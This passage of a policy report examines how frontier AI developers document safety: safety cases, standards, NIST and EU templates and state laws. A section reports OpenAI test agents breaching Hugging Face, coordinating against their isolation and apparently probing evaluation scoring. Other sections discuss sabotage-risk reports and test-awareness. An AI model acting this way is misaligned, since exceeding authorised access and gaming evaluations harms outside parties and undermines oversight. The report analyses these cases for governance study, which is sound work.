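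Finally, a report must say whether there were notable uncertainties or disagreements. For full credit, it must briefly summarize them and explain how the company dealt with them. If there were none, the company must explain how it would have dealt with them. In the sample, three of eight team members disagree with the risk rating, for different reasons. Two of three outside experts agree with the majority, and the company's leaders keep the rating but bring forward the next evaluation.

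Disagreement inside a company is valuable evidence for outsiders because the dissenters have seen results that may never become public. But it is easy to suppress, since employees may keep quiet if they expect their objections to be published. The company could then truthfully report that nobody objected. NIST's default profile has an optional field for how the organisation reviews its decisions, but it doesn't mention dissenting views or the time available for review.

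### Standards for arguments in other industries

Two existing standards show that a committee can sometimes standardise the argument that a product is safe, even if each product is safe or unsafe for different reasons. A general inability to standardise such arguments therefore doesn't explain the gap in NIST's template.

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 sets out what an assurance case, an argument about any important property of a system, such as safety or security, must contain. A conforming case has a main claim, evidence, an argument that connects them, and the underlying assumptions. There are usually several levels of narrower claims between the main claim and the evidence. The standard doesn't prescribe a notation. It comes from the ISO/IEC subcommittee on software and systems engineering, which shares a parent committee with SC 42, the subcommittee on AI.

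The committee could agree on these rules partly because they cover only the structure of the case, not the quality of its contents. Tamarack AI's five-premise argument could probably conform to them even if the only support for the last premise were an employee's guess, as long as the guess was placed where the rules require.

UL 4600 is a standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, first published in 2020 and adopted by a voting panel at UL, an American standards organisation. It requires the developer to build a safety case and lists many hazards and common mistakes to consider. Some items are mandatory, but the developer may depart from others if it explains why. The standard also requires an independent assessment. But it sets no minimum mileage or maximum number of crashes, and a vehicle can conform without being safe.

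Committees can therefore agree on the form of an argument and the topics it must cover, but both standards, like STREAM, leave people to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Lists like those in UL 4600 would be harder to write for frontier AI, because engineers know far more about how road vehicles cause harm than about how a new model might.

Frontier developers could already use ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 to write a safety case, since the standard isn't limited to one industry. NIST's rules would also allow a profile with a required field for a safety case that meets the standard. The base template is loose because it has to suit every kind of model, but a profile written only for frontier models could be stricter.

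### Objections to safety cases

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised this objection to safety cases in 2011. A British Nimrod military aircraft had already caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

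Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for dangers. STREAM's criteria on falsification and disagreement also work against this bias, as does the independent assessment in UL 4600. These measures help only if the reviewer sees the raw evidence and can displease the developer without serious consequences.

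A tidy argument may also make readers too confident. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of each of Tamarack AI's five premises and treats them as independent. The chance that all five are true is 0.9^5, or 59%. The model could be harmless for other reasons even if a premise is false, so the remaining 41% is not the chance of disaster. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the reader would have to be about 99% sure of each premise. A developer could reduce the problem by stating how confident it is in each premise and adding a separate argument, such as one about its filters.

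Critics may object that the evidence is too immature to support a written safety argument, and they would be largely right. Nobody has an established way to show that elicitation was sufficient, or to predict what users will do with a model in six months. But the objection applies equally to releasing a model on the strength of a list of scores, because a developer that releases a model without a written argument is still assuming something about its future users. Writing the assumption down doesn't make it better supported, but it lets others see that the support is weak. If a premise has no support at all, the honest course is to delay the release or rely on a different argument.

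A more practical objection is that a full safety case can take a specialist team months, and a small company may have no such team. But much of the work would be testing that a frontier developer has to do anyway. Tamarack AI could set out its five premises and the evidence for each in a few pages, then reuse the structure for its next model, as long as it checked every premise again.

### Developers' own arguments in 2025 and 2026

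Developers' safety policies already contained rough outlines of such arguments in 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires that, before release, a system that reaches "High" capability have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI can therefore justify a release by showing either that the system is below the "High" threshold or that its safeguards are sufficient.

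*All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes similar promises from other companies. Anthropic promised to write an "affirmative case" that would identify the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind's plan required the company's governance bodies to approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold.

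Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall judgement but not with all of the reasoning. METR could assess the reasoning separately because Anthropic had published its argument as well as its conclusion. For Claude Opus 5.5, part of the reasoning about misalignment is in the August 2026 Risk Report, so the system card alone doesn't contain the whole argument.

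Anthropic's argument for placing Opus 5.5 below CB-2, the level for novel weapons, relies on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, so it depends on the earlier judgement of that model being right. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparisons with other models can produce a "ratcheting" effect, in which each new model looks acceptable beside the last while the absolute level of capability becomes worrying. For example, five successive improvements of three points add up to a rise of 15 points. Anthropic also notes that Opus 5.5 shares several of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses, which gives some protection against this effect because it identifies things the model still can't do.

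OpenAI went further on training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

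OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's internal use or release. For instance, OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set levels at which this recognition blocks further progress. It also recommends storing records of agents' actions so that nobody can alter them.

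IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes the proposed review. Several senior managers, such as a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would examine the safety case, and each could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews.

Most of these guidelines describe good practices, but a list of practices, like a list of test results, is not an argument. A company could follow them all without explaining why, together, they make a training run safe enough. The vetoes could help, because several people would have to find the explanation convincing, but all of them would work for the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubted that the plan would be enough but thought that fully implementing it would put the industry "miles ahead" of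 where it was. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form a safety standards body by early 2027. That body could address how to argue that a model is safe.

OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that by 18 November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. It said that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on containment and trains frontier models without live internet access. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this is an argument from control. OpenAI added that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, and in a formal standard "may" would make that review optional.

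About two weeks later, OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring all companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, they favour basing the thresholds on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

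A perplexity threshold could determine when a company has to produce a safety case, but would contribute little to the argument itself. A model that predicts text better is probably more capable in general, but perplexity doesn't measure whether the model can help a novice make a weapon. The company would still need a threat model and a test of the relevant skill.

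## Which risks and which parts of a system are covered

A text on safety reporting may cover an organisation's procedures, a model or a whole system, and it may cover many kinds of harm or only a few. A developer can therefore follow the text faithfully and still leave out what a particular reader most needs. Suppose Tamarack AI makes a sound argument that Tamarack 3 can't help novices build a biological weapon. That argument is no use to a hospital that wants to know whether the model gives some patients worse advice, or to a security team that wants to know what the model does when it runs unsupervised on a company's servers.

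### Records of how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is a standard for organisations of any size that provide or use products with AI in them. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation must assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them, assess the effects on people and society, audit itself and correct its failings. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), an annex lists 38 controls, or measures for managing risk, under nine objectives. The controls include keeping technical documentation and telling users about incidents.

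The organisation makes most of the important choices itself. It decides which of its activities the management system covers and can leave out controls if it justifies each omission in writing. ISO/IEC deliberately avoided specific guidance on processes such as risk management, and Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, calls the standard "light on detail". The standard also doesn't define which risks are high or unacceptable. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* explains that those definitions come from the context, contracts or the law.

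ISO/IEC defines risk more broadly than a frontier safety report does, as the "effect of uncertainty". That effect can be good or bad, and a delayed product launch could count. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review by researchers, takes its narrower vocabulary from ISO's guide to safety and considers only measures that make harm less likely or less severe. It leaves out transferring or accepting a risk, which ISO's general approach to risk management allows. Insurance against lawsuits, for example, reduces a company's risk without protecting anyone the company might hurt.

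ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, is closer to a safety report because it deals with the effects of a particular AI system. ISO (2025) describes it as guidance for assessing how a system and its foreseeable applications may affect individuals, groups or society. Its contents list (ISO/IEC, 2025) includes the system's intended uses, data, models and deployment environment, the people it affects, its benefits and harms, and its failures and foreseeable misuse.

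In the final draft of January 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) recommended making documentation of the assessment process available to interested parties "where appropriate". The company decides when that is, so outsiders might still learn nothing. A company may also choose to assess only "high-risk" systems, in which case ISO/IEC advised it to write down how it defines the term.

### Good records and no published results

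Suppose Tamarack AI sets up a management system under ISO/IEC 42001 that covers all its work on Tamarack 3. Its staff identify biological misuse as a risk, run the virology test and record the score of 41 out of 100. They choose an output filter as a control, name a manager responsible for it and schedule a review every six months. An auditor reads the records, interviews the staff and finds no problems, so the company gets its certificate.

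None of this requires the company to publish the score, or even disclose that it ran the test. The company could truthfully announce on its website that it manages AI risks to an international standard. A certificate of this kind shows that an organisation has an audited process for finding and treating risks, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it doesn't show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

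Companies that build large models hold such certificates, including Alibaba Cloud, which received one from the China Quality Certification Centre, or CQC (2024), in August 2024. The certificate doesn't show whether Alibaba tested its models for dangerous capabilities or what any tests found. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) names five other companies as having published and updated fuller safety frameworks, and according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba did not answer the index's survey. Neither fact proves that Alibaba published nothing on the subject, so the Tamarack case shows only what the standard permits and isn't evidence of what Alibaba did.

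The certificate could make a thin public report look better. Amironesei and Dunietz let developers list certifications under Governance in NIST's template for public documentation. If Tamarack AI added its certificate to its two-line report, it would have filled in the base template's only required field and its only recommended field without reporting a test result.

The records are still useful, because a company that has to name someone responsible for each risk is less likely to overlook a risk, and a regulator with the power to demand the files would find them organized. But they mostly serve the company's staff and auditors, while a safety report is for people who can't see the files.

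### Where the model ends

NIST's template covers datasets and models but not whole systems, so it covers only some safeguards. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its parameters, so a developer may describe it under Training. The template leaves out guardrail classifiers, the separate programs that check a model's output and block dangerous answers, because they are part of the system, even if they block the same requests.

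Test results for a model and for the product built on it can differ widely. Suppose testers send Tamarack 3 100 dangerous requests, and the model answers 40 of them. The product's filter then blocks 36 of those answers, so only four reach the user. Most customers need the product figure of four, but the model figure of 40 is relevant to a trusted customer with unfiltered access or a thief who has copied the parameters. A safety report should give both figures and label them.

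NIST's draft allows a developer to do this. A document may contain extra top-level fields, so Tamarack AI could add one called "Safeguards". The default profile's monitoring field also mentions classifiers as one way to watch a model after release. But the template doesn't call for a description of the filter or a test of how well it works.

Amironesei and Dunietz give two reasons for the boundary. They consider documentation of whole systems less mature, with too little literature to support a standard. They also found no principled way to include some system components and exclude others, and they invite suggestions.

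The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties group, objected to the boundary when NIST published its outline. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the group argued that many of AI's most significant risks come from the way components interact. It had also found several research frameworks for documenting systems, which seems to conflict with NIST's claim about the literature. However, a few frameworks may not amount to the settled practice that standards writers look for. The group asked NIST to at least make whole systems a subject of future work, and the July draft leaves them to future work without setting a date.

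For frontier models, NIST's second reason is the weaker one, because a developer can list the safeguards that were on during a test, as STREAM already recommends, without a theory of which components belong to a model.

### Lists of harms

NIST's broadest list of harms is in its generative AI profile of July 2024. This is a companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, not a profile of the documentation template. It sets out 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

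- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confidently stated falsehoods
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of privacy
- environmental damage
- harmful bias and sameness of output
- misplaced trust in AI, or emotional dependence on it
- damage to the reliability of public information
- weaker computer security, including easier cyberattacks
- infringement of intellectual property
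- obscene or abusive content
- problems with components from other suppliers

The profile includes severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, but it gives them the same standing as the other risks and doesn't specify how to report a test for any of them in anything like STREAM's detail. It has no entry for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. NIST restricted the profile to risks with an existing evidence base and left out speculative ones from more advanced future systems. That rule was reasonable in 2024, but the list needs revising as the systems change.

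ISO/IEC 42005 is broader still, covering benefits as well as harms. Its introduction gives discrimination, environmental harm and job losses as examples of people's concerns. However, the final draft defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as unintended use that can result from the readily predictable behaviour of *intended users*. This definition comes from product safety, where a typical case is a child who swallows part of a toy. A company could read it as excluding a terrorist who signs up for a chatbot, because the developer didn't design the chatbot for terrorists. The company could still record the danger as a "sensitive use", which the draft defines as any use that can have a significant adverse impact.

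The "Risk and Impact Analyses" field in the default profile of NIST's documentation template may cover any kind of harm, but Amironesei and Dunietz recommend it only once someone has documented harm from the model or a similar one. A developer who fills it in should describe the known risks that remain after its safeguards. The only danger named for generative models is illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse. Oddly, the matching field for datasets is required rather than recommended under the same condition. If a dataset and the model trained on it had both caused documented harm, the developer would have to include a risk analysis for the dataset but could leave out the one for the model.

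Researchers tend to start from a few severe harms. Version 1 of STREAM covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological capability, so a report could get a full score while leaving out cyberattack and loss of control. Other researchers cover those two risks in templates for safety cases. A developer who wanted equally detailed guidance on all three would have to combine documents that different people wrote for different purposes.

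Some official guidance is just as selective. In 2024 and 2025, NIST's AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, drafted advice on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) cover the risk that people will deliberately misuse these models to cause harm. This includes misuse for weapons and cybercrime, but not bias or unintended harm.

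### Advice that depends on the release

The Partnership on AI's October 2023 guidance on deploying foundation models gives developers a list that depends on the type of model and the type of release. The developer first chooses one of three types of model: narrow models for a specialised purpose, advanced models, and frontier models that go well beyond the current state of the art. It then chooses one of four types of release: open access, where anyone can download the model; restricted access through a hosted service; a limited release for research; and closed development, where the model stays almost entirely inside the organisation.

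The developer's answers determine which of the Partnership's guidelines apply, up to a maximum of 22. The developer of a small translation model gets a short list, while a frontier developer gets most of them. The full set includes outside safety tests, incident reports, fair treatment of data workers and disclosure of environmental effects. Because a developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded, the Partnership advised frontier developers to start with restricted access and consider open release once they had more confidence in their safeguards.

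In 2024 it added advice on openly released models. The advice divides the work of reducing risk among the companies that build, host and adapt these models. This fills a gap, because the original developer may have no contact with the company that later removes a safeguard.

Sorting models this way avoids NIST's problem of writing one template for every kind of model, but the guidelines are still general. One, for instance, calls for internal safety evaluations but, unlike STREAM, doesn't prescribe details of elicitation or uncertainty. Developers also have to categorize their own models, and they may prefer the category that requires less work.

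### The case for breadth

The civil-rights groups that commented on NIST's draft on benchmark tests, AI 800-2, were worried about harms that are already happening. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations signed NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) on 31 March. NFHA had tried out the draft by testing several language models' house recommendations for racial bias and for steering, which means directing buyers towards different neighbourhoods because of their race. It concluded that the highest-stakes choice is the initial one of what to measure, because evaluators who don't plan to look for discrimination can miss it even if they run the rest of the test perfectly.

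The coalition wants evaluators to test for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means a system gives different answers to people who differ only in a protected characteristic, such as race or religion. Disparate impact means one group ends up worse off even if the system applies the same rule to everyone, as when a model relies on postcodes that correlate closely with race.

The coalition asks for results broken down by group because an overall average can hide differences between groups. Suppose Tamarack AI sends its model the same 500 housing enquiries twice, changing only the buyer's apparent race. The model recommends a neighbourhood with good schools to 45% of the buyers in one group and 25% in the other. A report that gave only the overall rate of 35% would hide this difference. The coalition also asks for documentation of whether each benchmark could detect such differences.

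The coalition proposes a stricter tier of evaluation, with human oversight and compulsory monitoring after deployment, for housing, lending, criminal justice, employment, health care, child welfare and education. It also wants evaluators to use human reviewers and field tests alongside automated benchmarks, because NFHA staff checked the raw data by hand and found invented answers and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. The letter contains no figures on how often the models steered buyers, so it is better evidence about testing methods than about the size of the problem.

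The coalition's broadest argument is that developers tend to improve whatever a well-known evaluation measures, so a harm missing from the evaluation may get less attention in the model as well as in the report. This applies equally to biological misuse, and it is a good reason to take any list of harms seriously.

A frontier developer could object that it can't test its model for every use. A mortgage lender, for example, knows its own applicants and the law that applies to them, and the model's behaviour may depend heavily on the lender's instructions. The coalition partly answers this objection by proposing that NIST help create public benchmarks for each field. A developer could then run a standard housing test and report the results, although the lender would still have to test its own product.

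### The case for depth

Researchers who focus on severe harm can argue that it may leave little chance to learn from experience. A company that finds discrimination in its housing tool can correct it, though too late for the people already hurt, whereas a single successful biological attack could kill a great many people before anyone revised a report.

Detail also requires specialist knowledge. STREAM could ask whether the developer had compared its automated graders with experts because it drew on knowledge of how virology tests go wrong. Equally useful criteria for child welfare would have required different advisers. A report that covers everything may also be hard to use. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that long documents can overwhelm readers and strain the organisations that must write and update them.

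These are good reasons to limit the subject of a single scheme, but they don't show that a developer's whole report should be narrow. The housing test could be as rigorous as anything in STREAM. If we treat the two groups' results as independent, the 95% interval for the difference of 20 percentage points runs from about 14 to 26 points. Comparing the paired enquiries directly would probably narrow it. The report could also give the prompts, state whether the filters were on and describe how the company checked the grading. If specialists in each field wrote a scheme this detailed, a developer could combine the ones that applied to its model.

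The conflict is over staff and time, because people who spend two weeks on housing tests can't spend those weeks on biological ones. The choice depends on how likely and serious each harm is, and on whether someone else could do the work. Many organisations can test a public model for bias, but only the developer and outsiders it gives access to can test an unreleased one for dangerous capabilities.

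### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, while OpenAI was evaluating their cyberattack skills. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

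A developer's release report is poorly timed to warn of an accident like this one. If the agents were running on an unreleased model, no release report existed yet. If the model was public, its report could have warned of the danger, but only if the text that OpenAI followed had called for such a warning. The table shows what each text would have added.

| Text | Before the attack | After the attack |
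|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 300-1, default profile | no field for the security of a test environment or for agents working together | recommends an incident report and a risk analysis, under certain conditions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | a risk assessment, if the company's chosen scope included internal testing | correction of any failure to meet the standard |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | possibly an analysis under system failures | advises reassessment if the system or its environment changes |
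| STREAM, version 1 | outside its subject | outside its subject |

NIST's conditions cover the attack on Hugging Face better after the fact. The default profile recommends incident reports if a model was in use before the developer published that version of the document, though a developer might argue that an internal test isn't "use". The attack was also a publicly documented harm, so the profile would recommend a risk analysis for later models similar to the one involved, but only after Hugging Face had been attacked.

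ISO/IEC 42001 could have applied earlier, because its processes run all year, not just at releases. But it requires an organisation to document the risks it has identified, so if nobody had thought of hundreds of agents cooperating, the records could have been complete without mentioning it. The definition of misuse in the draft of ISO/IEC 42005 doesn't cover this case either, because no user misused anything.

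A version of STREAM for cyberattack would have done somewhat better. It would presumably have called for the agents' scores, tools and safeguards, and readers would have learned from high scores that the agents could break into real systems. But STREAM's threat models describe a person who wants to cause harm with a model's help. In July, the agents did the damage themselves, from inside a test meant to measure the danger. STREAM has no criterion on whether a test environment can contain the model.

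Only a document written before the test began could have been useful in advance. Among the researchers, Buhl and colleagues come closest to calling for one, because they propose that developers justify development as well as release. A safety case for the test would have needed the premise that the agents couldn't reach outside systems, and a reviewer could have asked for the evidence. In 2023 the Partnership on AI had also suggested that developers of frontier models publish a "pre-systems card" on their planned tests and risk management before development starts. Neither document would have made the test environment secure, but either could have prompted someone to ask, before 11 July, what would happen if the agents got out.

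## Who can enforce each kind of guidance

A safety case for the July test could have helped only if someone had the power to require one. None of the four texts in that comparison obliges a developer to use it, but each can still bind a developer in one of four ways.

A developer's own claim of conformity is the weakest basis for enforcement, because a developer can avoid the legal risk by not making the claim. If Tamarack AI announces that its report conforms to NIST's default profile, but the report lacks the version number the profile requires, the announcement is false. A customer who relied on it might have grounds to sue, and consumer-protection agencies can act against companies that deceive the public.

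With certification, an outside auditor checks the claim and can refuse the certificate or later withdraw it. With a contract, the customer sets the condition. If a hospital group buys Tamarack 3 on the condition that the company documents it under a particular profile, a missing field is a breach of contract. A government can impose the same condition on everything it buys.

Lastly, a legislature can refer to the text in a law, which can apply even to developers that have made no claim, hired no auditor and signed no contract. The effect depends on how the law words the reference. Under one law, meeting a standard may count as compliance, while another may only require a company to explain how it uses standards.

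### Certificates, schemes and scores

Independent certification bodies, rather than ISO itself, already certify organizations against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what those bodies need to audit such systems competently. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. An auditor who finds a serious failing can demand a correction and suspend the certificate if the organization doesn't make it.

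The auditor can enforce only what the standard requires. It could object if Tamarack AI skipped its six-monthly review, but not if the company kept its test score secret. The company chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient, although accreditation limits this.

No certification exists yet for NIST's draft documentation standard, AI 300-1. However, Amironesei and Dunietz note in the draft's fourth footnote that a conformity assessment scheme can require what the standard only recommends. A certification body or a group of insurers could therefore adopt the default profile and reject any report that omits a recommended field.

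At present, three of the profile's 71 entries are required in all cases. If a scheme made every recommendation compulsory, that number would rise to 20, and up to 23 more could be required, depending on the profile's conditions. Tamarack AI would have to publish its test score. But the footnote covers only recommendations, so the company could still leave out the confidence interval, which is optional, and its elicitation methods, which have no field. A stricter profile would have to close both gaps.

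STREAM has no certificates and no rules for claiming conformity. Anyone can grade a report and publish the result, and the only penalty for a low grade is harm to the developer's reputation. A buyer could demand a minimum score in a contract, but graders can disagree, so the contract would also have to name the grader.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a voluntary reporting framework in February 2025. It grew out of a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Participating companies answer a common set of questions on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers, vague or careful, without verifying them. Publication still has some value because employees, journalists and rival companies can compare the answers with what they know, and it is easier to hold a company to account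 for a false public statement than for silence.

| Text | Claim that can be false | Certification | Contract | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | yes | yes, for the management system | a buyer can demand the certificate | California requires large developers to describe their approach to international standards |
| NIST AI 300-1 (draft) | yes, for the template or a named profile | possible, if someone sets up a scheme | a buyer can name a profile | might count among national standards once final |
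| STREAM | only a false statement about a score | no | possible, with a named grader | might count as best practice if the industry adopts it |
| OECD framework | false answers | no | a buyer can demand participation | no direct role in the laws below |

### The presumption in European law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. These providers must assess and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

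Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, offers two routes for showing compliance. One is to follow a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that a standards body adopts at the European Commission's request. A provider that does so gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the Commission assumes the provider has met its duties unless it has a reason to conclude otherwise. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a standard on testing would not protect a provider with poor security.

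Neither an international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 nor a NIST document creates a presumption of conformity by itself, however many companies hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A European standard could include text from either, but the presumption would come from the European standard.

Until a harmonised standard for these duties is published, providers may rely on a code of practice to show compliance. Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Providers that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, demonstrate compliance by other means. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign. According to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*,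 Meta's chief global affairs officer complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

### What the Code requires in a Model Report

Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting over nine months and took several rounds of comments from providers, civil society and other experts. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow this chapter.

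A signatory must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how the company reached its decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

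The demand for safety margins goes further than STREAM. Tamarack AI's corrected interval extends past its own threshold, so the company has no margin and would have to account for that.

The signatory must also report all evaluation results relevant to the risks and explain how it ran and scored the tests, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with any human baselines. For each relevant evaluation, it must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five random samples are better evidence than one example chosen by the developer, who could pick the most flattering one.

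The Code sets a minimum for elicitation that STREAM lacks. Evaluators must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being assessed, as well as the tools and scaffolding that users are expected to have. If Tamarack AI is worried about a small group with $15,000 and a few months, testing the model with one plain prompt would not meet that minimum.

The Code also requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. Evaluation teams must have adequate time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. METR had ten business days for its capability tests of Claude Opus 5.5. The AI Office could ask whether that was adequate, but the shorter period doesn't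 show a breach, because the 20-day figure is an example and METR's work was only one part of the testing.

For its most capable models, a company normally has to update the report at least every six months. It must also update the report if something, such as an incident involving a similar model, seriously undermines the report's justification.

The Code gives the AI Office most of what researchers want to see but requires companies to publish much less. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. Companies must publish only a summary, with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive details from the summary.

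### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't penalise providers for neglecting them until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission says its AI Office used the year in between to receive information and hold technical discussions with providers about their practices.

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the Commission's main enforcement powers. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to correct a problem, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

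Access to the model may be more useful to a regulator than the power to impose fines, because it lets the regulator test whether better prompts would have raised a score by, say, ten points. A regulator that has only the developer's documents can check whether they are complete and consistent, but it can't run that test.

The powers are useful only if the AI Office has staff who can use them. The experts who led the chapter's drafting wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also urged the Commission to copy the British AI Security Institute's recruiting methods, such as paying more than government normally does. By December 2026 the powers had been in force for only four months, too short a time to show how strictly the Commission will read the Code.

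### State laws in America

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Tamarack AI's two-line document, which satisfied NIST's base template, contains only two of these seven items, the release date and the restrictions.

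Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party involvement. They can put all this in a system card. Tamarack AI could probably comply by writing that it had tested for biological risk, that the result was below its threshold and that no outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require developers to report the number of questions, the elicitation methods or an uncertainty interval. They are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures. An ISO document would express this with "should".

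The law is similarly loose about standards. It requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". It doesn't name any standard that a developer must follow, so a company could explain that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and decided to use only parts of it.

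Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. One, collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The bill that passed contained neither provision. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

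SB 53 still has some force. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and no developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was in good faith and reasonable. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's Attorney General can sue for. Because $1 million is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, the publicity from a lawsuit might cost the company more than the penalty.

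The New York legislature first passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act than the one finalised in 2026. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the earlier version because it barred companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under that version, the state could have acted against a company whose model was dangerous even if the company had met its paperwork requirements. The final version is much closer to California's law and concentrates on disclosure. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody could enforce its main duties in December 2026.

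Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028, a provision that California dropped. The value of these audits will depend on what the auditor checks the developer against. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework will approve a company with a weak framework, as long as the company followed it.

### Precise duties and vague ones

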